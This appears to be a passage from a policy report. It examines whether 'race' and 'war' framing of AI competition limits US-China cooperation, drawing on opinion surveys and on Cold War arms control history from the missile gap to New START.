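Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau compared race and war language directly in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) against Climate Change* (2017). They had Americans read a short article about climate change that described cutting emissions as either a war or a race. Compared with those who read about a race, those who read about a war saw climate change as more urgent and more dangerous, and said they were more willing to change their own behaviour. In a 2018 review, *War Metaphors in Public Discourse*, the researchers concluded that war metaphors reliably convey urgency, but that their effects can be good or bad depending on the context.

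In the climate experiment, the enemy was a shared danger. If war language makes defeating the named enemy seem more urgent, talk of a "war" on runaway AI might increase support for joint safety measures, while talk of a "war" with China over AI might reduce it. The experiment did not test war language about a rival country, and willingness to save energy at home is very different from support for an arms control agreement.

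### Can Beijing climb down?

Chinese citizens also disapprove of empty threats, even though their leaders do not face competitive elections. Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, repeated Tomz's design in China in 2014, replacing the president with the Chinese government. They surveyed 1,037 adults in February and 2,224 in October. Making a verbal threat and backing down raised disapproval by 5.6 points in February and 14 in October, or 12 points in the two surveys combined. Only about 200 people read each version in February, so that result alone could easily be chance, but the combined result is too large for that.

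A further experiment, about a promised UN peacekeeping mission, showed that citizens also disapprove of abandoned commitments, a finding more relevant to AI. If Beijing publicly promised to report serious AI incidents and then failed to, it might face disapproval at home, and that risk should make the promise slightly more credible to Washington. Li and Chen drew their respondents from an online panel whose members were younger, better educated and more urban than the population as a whole. They say citizens can show displeasure through social media, complaints to government agencies and the National People's Congress. Pressure through these channels can worry a government even if it doesn't remove it from power.

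In two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, found that explicit threats to use force made Chinese citizens disapprove more of later inaction. But approval of the government rose when citizens heard bluster (vague, ultimately empty threats), the argument that restraint now would bring success later, or reminders of past injustice by foreign powers. A Chinese leader who talks about national strength in AI without promising anything specific therefore probably gives up little freedom to sign an agreement, and could defend limits on AI as restraint that will bring success later.

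In 2015, Quek and Johnston gave Chinese respondents a hypothetical conflict with Japan and tested five ways a leader could justify concessions (*Can China Back Down?*, 2018). Approval rose above the baseline when the leader replaced force with economic sanctions, appealed to China's peaceful identity, cited the cost of conflict to development, or accepted UN mediation. It fell below the baseline when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks.

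At least two of those justifications, peaceful identity and economic development, would suit an AI agreement. Chinese state television can also move viewers toward a new official position, at least for a couple of days. This evidence suggests that a one-party state has considerable room to back down from its own rhetoric, but much less when it is under visible American pressure. American voters seem to react similarly to Russian pressure. The evidence comes from a survey experiment in *A Preference for War*, in which a large national sample of US adults considered American and Russian claims to a resource-rich part of the Arctic.

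If the same holds for AI, an American boast that China had been forced to accept limits would do more to stop Beijing signing than anything in the Chinese press. But the experiments dealt with territory and military force, on which Chinese opinion may be stronger than on software. They also measured how citizens rate their government, and a Chinese leader may care more about party and military elites.

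### Messages about an AI race

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019, describes the experiment that comes closest to testing race language about AI. It was a randomized test on Americans. All respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a National Security Council official and called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

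Respondents then considered two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if that worsened the arms race. The other was to work hard at cooperating with China, for example through common safety standards, even if the United States had to give up some advantages. Neither the call to stay ahead of China nor the Hawking article made much difference to either answer. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military investment by 27%.

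The experiment can't show that the race frame does nothing, because everyone had already read about an arms race, including the people who saw no article. It compared more race language with less, so it can't show how people would have answered if nobody had mentioned a race. The single positive result is also doubtful. The Musk and Hawking articles carried the same warning, yet only one of them worked. With three articles and two questions, the chance that at least one of the six effects would pass the usual test of significance by luck is roughly one in four.

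On average, Americans weakly supported both outspending China on military AI and agreeing on safety standards with it, and their two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Many respondents evidently saw no contradiction between the policies, although the war-risk article made people more likely to treat them as alternatives. If most voters see no contradiction either, a politician who talks about the race does not automatically turn them against cooperation.

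Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in 2025 or 2026 that varies whether AI is described as a race and then measures support for regulation, faster development or cooperation with China, though one may exist in a working paper. Without such an experiment, the claim that race language changes what people will accept lacks its most direct test, and that language is now far more common than in 2019.

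*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports a related experiment in which Chinese internet users were randomly reminded either of the AI competition between the two countries or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. They were then asked about sharing personal data with companies and with the central and local governments. The study's registered plan, *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*, also called for some participants to read about companies violating people's privacy. As the published article's title indicates, reminders of the conflict made people more willing to share. Privacy is not AI safety, but the result is relevant because a government can describe protecting either one as slowing the country down.

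*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 2,142 people in the United States. Messages that stressed AI's benefits to the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. One short message can therefore change opinion on AI rules. It is unknown whether a message about China would also do so, or whether its effect would outlast the survey.

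### Safety rules at the price of the lead

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argue that strict rules would let China pull ahead. When pollsters present this trade-off, most voters choose the rules. In a March 2025 survey reported in Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% of American voters wanted strict rules even if they slowed innovation, and 20% preferred fewer rules. The wording favoured strict rules, because it said they would make AI "safe and fair" and described the alternative as accepting more risk.

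In April 2026 the firm asked 2,702 registered voters a harder question, about stricter rules that might give China the lead. A majority still chose the rules, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Even with China mentioned, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. This is the closest thing to a test of how race language affects recent American opinion, and it suggests that mentioning China does not reverse the majority. The comparison is loose, because different people answered different questions a year apart.

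Voters also want the United States to lead in AI. In the March 2025 survey, a majority supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's development of AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports similar views, while Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports weaker support. Of the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed in June 2026, 43% said U.S. world leadership in AI was extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. Only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead. A president who says that the country is winning and can safely make a deal would have to persuade many people who believe it is losing.

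*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a March survey commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that wants protection from AI companies. Polls often reflect their sponsors' interests, but Gallup found much the same order of priorities in research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological leadership. In the Gallup research, Americans favoured US advancement in AI but gave priority to rules on safety and data security, and majorities supported developing AI in cooperation with other countries.

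Almost all these questions are about domestic rules. A voter who would accept slower American development might still refuse an agreement with China, or might insist on one. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found some conservative men who worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China to do the same. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. Message testing of this kind involves few people and produces no reliable percentages, but it suggests one way fear of China could increase support for verified limits, since only a deal that binds both sides would address that fear. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, only 5% of Americans thought AI would have a positive effect on US-China relations.

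### What people want in both countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. Across all seven countries, putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, about four times the effect of either other feature.

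Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but too weakly for the result to be statistically significant. Their support for regulating AI at all was nonetheless among the highest. Respondents in most of the countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

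Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where opinion tends to follow a country's competitive position. Years of race talk in both countries could have produced the same result, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, neither public is pushing its government toward international rules. The survey measured views on international regulation in general, and someone who dislikes the idea of a world regulator could still welcome a direct agreement between the United States and China.

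Public opinion and the governments' recent diplomacy agree most closely on military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents judged six uses of AI, from decision support without lethal force to weapons that kill with no human involved. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Trump and Xi therefore would not have to defy the public to uphold the principle they agreed on at Shenzhen, that humans should stay involved in military AI decisions.

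The survey also gives reason to doubt that the shared-risk frame would restrain the military. Hawkish respondents supported military AI more, as expected, but so did people who saw AI as risky, although the researchers had predicted the opposite for that group. The researchers suggest that some people see the risks as a reason their country needs the technology. These are correlations, so they do not show that a speech about danger would raise support for weapons. In the GovAI experiment, however, the article about war risk reduced support for military investment, so it may matter whether people hear about a danger from the race itself or only about a dangerous technology.

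### The people who decide

People likely to influence government seem to care somewhat less about safety and more about winning than the average respondent. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Pew found that 50% of Americans with a bachelor's degree thought leadership in AI extremely or very important, against 39% of those without one, and RAND found that this view was stronger among people more familiar with the technology. None of these surveys sampled donors or members of Congress, so they show only which way opinion leans among the kinds of people likely to have influence.

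Pew's figure also differed by party, at 54% among Republicans and people who lean Republican and 34% on the Democratic side. A Republican president who signs limits with China has to defend them first to the voters who care most about the lead.

Polls also record stated preferences, which may be very different from what people vote on. Support that disappears at the first counterargument would be of little use to a negotiator. The University of Maryland's CISSM, a centre for security studies, addresses part of this problem by showing respondents arguments for and against each policy. A majority were convinced by the argument that making companies disclose their training data would violate the companies' right to privacy. Even so, 74% favoured requiring disclosure to the government on request, including 77% of Republicans. The survey presented the arguments one policy at a time, without the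 advertising and party pressure of a real campaign.

Presidents can ignore such majorities. The Carnegie Endowment (June 2026) recounts that Trump cancelled an executive order on AI because he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Legislators sided with the public in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision restricting state regulation of AI from a large budget bill. ExpertFile's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* discusses the vote alongside an April 2025 poll by the political scientists who wrote the piece, in which most Americans wanted AI regulated. But protecting states' power to regulate concedes nothing to China, so the vote is weak evidence of how the Senate would treat an agreement that limited both countries.

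## What happened when leaders negotiated arms control under hostile politics at home?

During the Cold War, American presidents negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with a government that most of their voters distrusted. These negotiations led to actual treaties, failures and Senate votes, whereas survey experiments can only measure how people judge imaginary deals. Historians can read many of the American records and some of the Soviet ones. Each outcome had several causes, so hostile language is never the only possible explanation.

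### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October a rocket of the same type launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States had not yet done either. Over the next three years American generals, senators and journalists warned of a "missile gap". They expected the Soviet Union to build enough ICBMs to destroy America's bombers on the ground.

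Soviet leaders encouraged the belief. The US Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959) traces the wording of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In November 1957 he spoke of ICBM "production". A year later he said that the country had successfully set up production, in January 1959 that it had organized "serial" production, and in February that it had mastered it. The official Soviet translators also changed their English from "serial" to "volume", which suggests larger numbers. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints an internal CIA history showing that the agency's analysts accepted the production claim as fact in June 1959.

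Khrushchev was bluffing. When his son asked him why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. In February 1960 the American intelligence agencies approved a forecast of the ICBMs that the Soviet Union would have ready on launchers. The CIA history sets it beside the number of launchers that later analysis established:

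| | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Forecast by most agencies | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest long-range estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made lower and more accurate estimates from the same evidence. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former Air Force secretary, took his case to President Dwight Eisenhower with the help of an executive at Convair, which built the Atlas ICBM. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign, saying of the Soviet Union that "they are going to be ahead of us" in missiles.

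Eisenhower doubted these claims, partly because an earlier alarm about Soviet bombers had proved false. He also had photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that flew secretly over Soviet territory, but he could not mention them in public. Symington and his allies knew nothing about the flights or the disagreements between the intelligence agencies, so they thought officials who denied the missile gap were foolish or dishonest.

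The missile gap controversy most clearly damaged diplomacy through its effect on U-2 flights. Bird and Bird write that Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months, partly because he hoped for an arms control agreement and Moscow was protesting them. He allowed them again as pressure grew at home to find out how many missiles the Soviet Union had. On 1 May 1960, Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. Two weeks later, Khrushchev broke up a summit in Paris at which Eisenhower had hoped to make progress on banning nuclear tests. The CIA history concludes that the controversy led directly to the loss of the plane.

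Talk of a missile gap pushed Eisenhower, who did not believe in the gap, to risk a spy flight that ruined the Paris summit, rather than leading legislators to reject a proposal. The summit's failure has other possible explanations. Any president planning to sign an arms limit would have wanted photographs of Soviet sites anyway, and Khrushchev may have been looking for a reason to leave. He was under pressure from China and his own military, and had made no headway in his dispute with the West over Berlin.

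The alarm also had honest causes. The Soviet test was real, Soviet secrecy was nearly total, and nobody had photographed most of the country. A CIA satellite first returned pictures in August 1960, and that one mission produced more usable coverage than all 24 U-2 flights. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that Khrushchev's missile force barely existed. US intelligence agencies cut their estimate sharply that September, after an expert panel concluded that the Soviet Union had at most 25 working launch pads. Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that conclusive proof that there was no missile gap came only in late 1961, so Kennedy could have believed in the gap in good faith when he campaigned on it.

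Putnam used the missile gap as his example of talk that might change voters' attitudes irreversibly. Belief in the gap turned out to be quite reversible, because Kennedy's own officials began to disown it within weeks of taking office. The weapons lasted longer, which is an example of lock-in. Washington had started or sped up about a dozen programmes for striking the Soviet Union, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs.

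### The test ban of 1963

Less than three years after campaigning on the missile gap, Kennedy concluded the first treaty that limited nuclear testing. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating a ban since 1958, and by early 1963 they disagreed mainly over inspections. Western seismologists could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. American opponents, including the physicist Edward Teller, argued that the Soviet Union would cheat and that the United States would lose its lead under a ban.

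Both leaders cited opposition at home. Washington had come down to about seven inspections a year, and Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept fewer. Khrushchev told Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between them, that he had talked his colleagues into accepting three and could not go back to them for more. The two governments then avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. They reached agreement between 15 and 25 July 1963.

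Hostility at home therefore helped make the agreement shallower but did not prevent it. Even a president with no domestic opposition might have refused to trust seismographs alone, and Soviet leaders disliked foreign inspectors whatever Americans said. Agreement was easier because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October and many parents feared radioactive fallout. The treaty's supporters had a shared-risk frame that voters could understand, since fallout drifted over everyone.

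Kennedy still had to satisfy the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty. They made their support conditional on four safeguards: the government would continue an active programme of underground tests, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere, and improve its ability to detect Soviet violations. Kennedy promised all four and confirmed them in writing to the Senate's leaders. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

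The promises led to more underground testing after the treaty. EBSCO notes this increase, and the United States conducted roughly two-thirds of all its nuclear tests after signing. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) had hoped that it would lead to further measures against the arms race. A ban on all tests would probably have restrained weapon designers much more, but no government had found terms that both the Senate and the Kremlin would accept.

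### Nixon in 1972

Richard Nixon built his career on anti-communism, so he is the usual example of the hawk's advantage. In Moscow in May 1972 he signed the two agreements known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted systems for shooting down incoming missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years.

Much of the bargaining took place out of sight of Nixon's critics. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in private, often without the knowledge of the official American delegation. The talks had stalled because Moscow wanted to limit only defences while Washington also wanted limits on offensive missiles. Kissinger and Dobrynin worked out a compromise, which the two governments announced on 20 May 1971, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms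 Limitation Talks*. The secrecy also caused trouble, because the two men left unclear whether the freeze on offensive missiles covered those on submarines, and the American negotiators who had to repair the omission resented it.

Nixon's reputation may have mattered less than the mood in Congress. In 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on whether to stop the American ABM system, and the Vietnam War had made military spending unpopular. Much of the pressure on Nixon came from people who wanted more arms control, and that pressure would have helped a dovish president too. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2.

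Hawks objected to the Interim Agreement, which left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 ICBM launchers and the United States with about 1,050. American negotiators had accepted this because the United States had more long-range bombers and was further ahead with MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and can aim each at a different target. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state who wanted to be president, said the numbers made the United States inferior. "Over the long run, there is no substitute for equal numbers of launchers", he told the Senate that August (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2009).

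Jackson proposed an amendment asking that no later treaty leave the United States with intercontinental forces inferior to the Soviet Union's. The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*). The administration had accepted the principle after Jackson dropped a harsher proposal, according to commentary reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). Nixon also made concessions on weapons. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and the Joint Chiefs backed SALT I on the understanding that Congress would fund new systems such as the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber.

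### From Jackson's amendment to SALT II

Jackson's amendment removed one option from the next round of talks. Because the two forces differed so much, the sides could have struck an unequal deal in which Moscow kept more launchers and Washington kept more missiles with several warheads. Kissinger explored such a deal in 1974. At Vladivostok that November, however, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev settled on an equal ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers for each side, a number that Ford could defend in the Senate. This is among the cases that come closest to negotiators dropping terms because of how they expected legislators to respond.

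Jackson then attacked the ceilings as too high because they let each side keep nearly everything it had. He wanted deep cuts on equal terms, so he did not oppose all limits. But equal terms were hard to achieve. Even with equal numbers of launchers, Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more, and critics could always choose another measure on which the United States was behind.

Jackson also influenced who negotiated. After SALT I, he pressed the administration to replace officials he thought too eager for agreement, and General Edward Rowny became the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks. Rowny retired when Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, then testified against the treaty.

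The negotiations slowed in 1976. Ford faced a challenge from Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, stopped using the word "détente" for his policy of easing tensions, and put off a final agreement until after the election, which he lost. That autumn the opponents of SALT organized. The CIA let a group of outside experts, Team B, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, write a rival assessment of Soviet aims. The team argued that Soviet leaders sought military superiority and believed they could win a nuclear war, and that the CIA had wrongly assumed they thought like Americans.

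Pipes also belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of former officials and academics that formed days after the 1976 election. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, became its most effective critic of SALT II. The committee said that the Soviet Union sought world dominance and that its lead in large, accurate missiles would soon let it threaten America's missiles in their silos, a danger known as the "window of vulnerability". The committee's members combined the race frame with something close to the war frame, since they thought the nation's survival was at stake.

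Historians and officials still disagree about Team B. In the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), defenders credit it with exposing bad habits in intelligence work, such as studying each Soviet weapon in isolation. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 1978 that the team had spent much of its effort criticizing old estimates instead of writing the alternatives to the new one that it had agreed to write. Someone also leaked a garbled, one-sided account of the secret dispute to the press, and the committee could not establish who.

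The fear had a factual basis. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) reports that the Soviet Union was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year in the mid-1970s. But it also reports that some American projections put the total as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s, and the Soviet force never reached half that number.

Carter caused some of the delay. In March 1977 he proposed much deeper cuts than Ford and Brezhnev had discussed, partly to win over Jackson. Brezhnev refused to abandon the Vladivostok terms, according to the Office of the Historian, and the negotiators needed two more years. American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996) also lists technological, diplomatic and military obstacles. A president without hostile critics might have finished negotiating in 1977, while easing tensions still had some support.

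### Did Afghanistan end SALT II?

Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling later to 2,250, so the Soviet Union would have had to scrap about 250. In *The United States and SALT* (1979), a broadcast debate, supporters said that the treaty placed equal limits on both sides for the first time. Opponents replied that it did not meet the standard in Jackson's amendment, and that the government had cancelled, delayed or stretched out every weapons programme promised in exchange for SALT I. Those promises had helped Nixon in 1972, but because they now looked broken, opponents could use them against Carter.

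In late summer American officials announced that they had found a Soviet army brigade in Cuba. It had been there for years, but Senator Frank Church, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and faced a hard re-election campaign in Idaho, demanded its withdrawal, and the dispute delayed SALT II by weeks. The Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty* describes the many letters and petitions against the treaty sent to Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader.

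Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay the debate on the treaty and never brought it back. The White House (1980) said the invasion had made considering the treaty "inappropriate at this time".

There is good evidence that the treaty was in trouble before the invasion. It needed 67 votes if every senator voted. Rowny recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, an oral history, that it had about 55 and had been "dead in the water for several months". He opposed the treaty, so he had reason to believe that the arguments against it had defeated it before the invasion did. But on 20 December, a week before the invasion, ten members of the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to call the treaty contrary to American security interests, none voted against, and seven abstained. Aides hostile to the treaty had already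 leaked a draft of that verdict, according to *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year*.

There is also evidence that the treaty could have recovered. *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* (Guidry, 1979) reported in October that it had passed its last major obstacle in the Foreign Relations Committee, and that Byrd was inclined to vote for it. Carter sought support through defence spending. He had approved the MX, a large new missile, shortly before the Vienna summit, and in December he offered a bigger five-year military budget. Nineteen senators had written to him with their worries about the treaty, and in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (1979) he thanked them for commending his defence plans. If Rowny's count was right and none of the nineteen was among his 55, Carter needed about twelve of them, which would have been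 difficult but not impossible. *Delay on SALT* (Southerland) reported that he planned to open the floor debate early in 1980 and hold the vote in early spring.

Domestic opposition and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan probably both contributed to the failure of SALT II. Seven years of argument about American inferiority, and the organized campaign that began in 1976, left the treaty about a dozen votes short and delayed the debate until a crisis overtook it. The invasion then made those votes impossible to find. Without the campaign, the Senate might have voted in the autumn of 1979, before the invasion. But Soviet conduct had helped make the campaign persuasive. Moscow had been building missiles fast and had helped its allies win wars in Angola and Ethiopia. Raymond Garthoff, a historian who had been on the SALT I delegation, thought that American politics had also made the invasion more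 likely, since a Kremlin that no longer expected much from Washington had less to lose.

Hostile politics kept the Senate from consenting to SALT II, but both sides broadly honoured its terms until 1986. Carter, Reagan and Brezhnev each said that their country would comply without ratification, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Reagan had condemned the treaty as "fatally flawed", according to the Los Angeles Times (1987), but he kept to its limits for five years. He did so partly because the Soviet Union's missile factories were running, and it could have expanded faster than the United States if both had abandoned the limits. The informal arrangement was weaker than a ratified treaty. The Soviet Union never had to make the planned cuts, each government accused the other of violations, and either could leave without notice.

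### Reagan, from "evil empire" to the INF treaty

In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". That November Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), missiles that could hit Europe from Soviet territory or Soviet territory from Europe. They left because new American missiles had started to arrive in West Germany and Britain. NATO had decided to send those missiles in 1979, while Carter was president, so Reagan's language does not by itself explain the walkout. No arms control talks took place for more than a year afterward.

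Reagan changed how he spoke about the Soviet Union before Mikhail Gorbachev took power. In a January 1984 speech, he imagined an ordinary Soviet couple and an ordinary American couple finding how much they had in common. Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev became leader. In 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that Reagan first accept limits on missile defence research. He also agreed to on-site inspections and to destroy about 1,850 missiles while the United States destroyed about 850. The treaty, signed that December, abolished a whole class of weapons and let each side check the other's compliance on the ground. It went as far as any previous arms control agreement.

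The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988. It was the first nuclear arms accord between the United States and the Soviet Union to get the Senate's approval since 1972, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Conservatives led by Jesse Helms stalled for days and failed to amend it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text* reported. One amendment would have postponed the treaty until the president certified that Moscow was complying with SALT II, which the Senate had never approved. Senators set the amendment aside by 89 votes to 8, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 570*.

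Reagan's reputation helped there. Rowny, by then his adviser, recalled in the oral history published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that his support surprised senators who had thought of him as an "inflexible hawk". An INF negotiator writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) gave two further reasons. His team had kept a core group of senators involved throughout the talks, so the treaty did not surprise them, and both parties wanted a success in an election year. Republicans could present the treaty as proof that military spending brought peace.

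The hawk's advantage explains the Senate's vote better than it explains the treaty. Reagan was just as hawkish in 1983, when there was no agreement, and the largest change between then and 1987 was in Moscow. Reagan also conceded little at home this time. Senators attached a condition on how presidents could interpret the treaty, and he objected to it in a statement on the day of the vote (Reagan Library 1988). But he did not have to promise a new weapon to get the treaty approved, having already built most of what the hawks wanted.

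### What New START cost

Barack Obama, who had no reputation as a hawk, made far larger concessions for a smaller change. The New START treaty, which he signed with Russia in April 2010, lowered the limit on deployed long-range warheads without requiring either side to destroy any. Its main opponent was Senator Jon Kyl, who in 1999 had led the campaign that defeated a complete ban on nuclear tests. Kyl wanted more money for the weapons laboratories and the ageing arsenal.

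The administration had already made an offer when the Republicans gained six Senate seats in the November elections. On 16 November Kyl said that he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty that year. "The price for New START just went up", a Senate staff member told Arms Control Today. Kyl eventually got a commitment of $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear arsenal and its laboratories, The Washington Times (2010) reported, and Obama wrote a letter endorsing all four planned phases of missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward* counted well over $100 billion more for missiles and bombers.

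The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, with Kyl and 25 other Republicans voting against it. Kyl seems to have held back from campaigning against the treaty because of the money. He said that this time he had not pressed his colleagues to vote no, as he had when he helped defeat another treaty in 1999. A campaign that persuaded seven supporters to vote no would have defeated New START.

It is hard to say how much of that spending was a concession to get the treaty approved. The laboratories were old and the missiles would need replacing in any case, so the treaty affected when some of the money was spent, not whether it was. According to the Congressional Record, one supporter argued in the Senate that reviewing the treaty had strengthened the consensus for modernizing the arsenal, and that this consensus would be harder to maintain without the treaty. The safeguards of 1963 were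 more clearly a concession, since the underground tests that the Joint Chiefs demanded defeated much of the purpose of a test ban.

Presidents who back new weapons to win support for a treaty can gain the consent of people who distrust the rival without changing their minds about it. But the weapons remain after the debate ends, and they may then alarm the other side. If a president fails to deliver the promised weapons, as critics accused Carter of doing with the SALT I programmes, the next treaty becomes harder to pass.

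### Navies, scientists and private talks

Some agreements never went to the Senate. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed one another, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement, signed during Nixon's visit to Moscow in 1972. It required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns at passing ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

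The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Reagan's "evil empire" speech and the Soviet walkout from arms talks in 1983. Quarrels disturbed some of the annual meetings but never ended them. Unlike SALT II, the agreement needed no Senate vote, and it limited no weapons, so nobody could say that it left the United States behind. The naval officers who carried it out wanted to keep their ships safe, and politicians had little to gain by attacking it. These same features make it weak evidence about deeper agreements, since rules for ships at sea did nothing to slow the growth of either arsenal.

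Private channels helped leaders at several points, including through Cousins in 1963 and Dobrynin in 1971. They let each side test an offer before its critics could call it a concession. Leaders still had to fight for approval afterward, and in 1972 Jackson objected to the numbers that the private talks had produced. The INF negotiators who kept senators informed won approval more easily than Nixon's did for the Interim Agreement, although they also had a better treaty.

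Scientists provided another route to arms control. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together Western and Soviet researchers who spoke as individuals but often had their governments' attention. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* examines what they and groups such as International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War achieved on the Soviet side in missile defence, nuclear testing and conventional forces. On missile defence, American scientists argued that a shield would only provoke the other side into building more missiles. Soviet leaders dismissed this argument when American officials made it in 1967, but accepted limits on such systems in 1972.

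Evangelista argues more broadly that because outsiders had few ways to influence Soviet policy, scientists had little influence until they reached the leader and a great deal once they had. Physicists who had talked for years with American colleagues helped persuade Gorbachev to suspend nuclear tests and to separate the INF treaty from the dispute over missile defence. If this is right, such contacts helped mainly by giving a future leader's advisers ideas and people they trusted, years before any negotiation could make use of them.

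Others think that the scientists' influence was negligible and that the Reagan administration deserves the credit. Money and technology could also explain Moscow's change on missile defence more simply, since its own system worked badly and the Americans were ahead. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, an interviewer noted Evangelista's remark that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. He later wrote in a forum published by ISSF, a network of security historians, that newer research gives a much fuller account of the Soviet participants than he had been able to. His account of the Gorbachev years has the most support, because the advisers can be named and the policy changed soon after they gave their advice.

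### When opinion hardened

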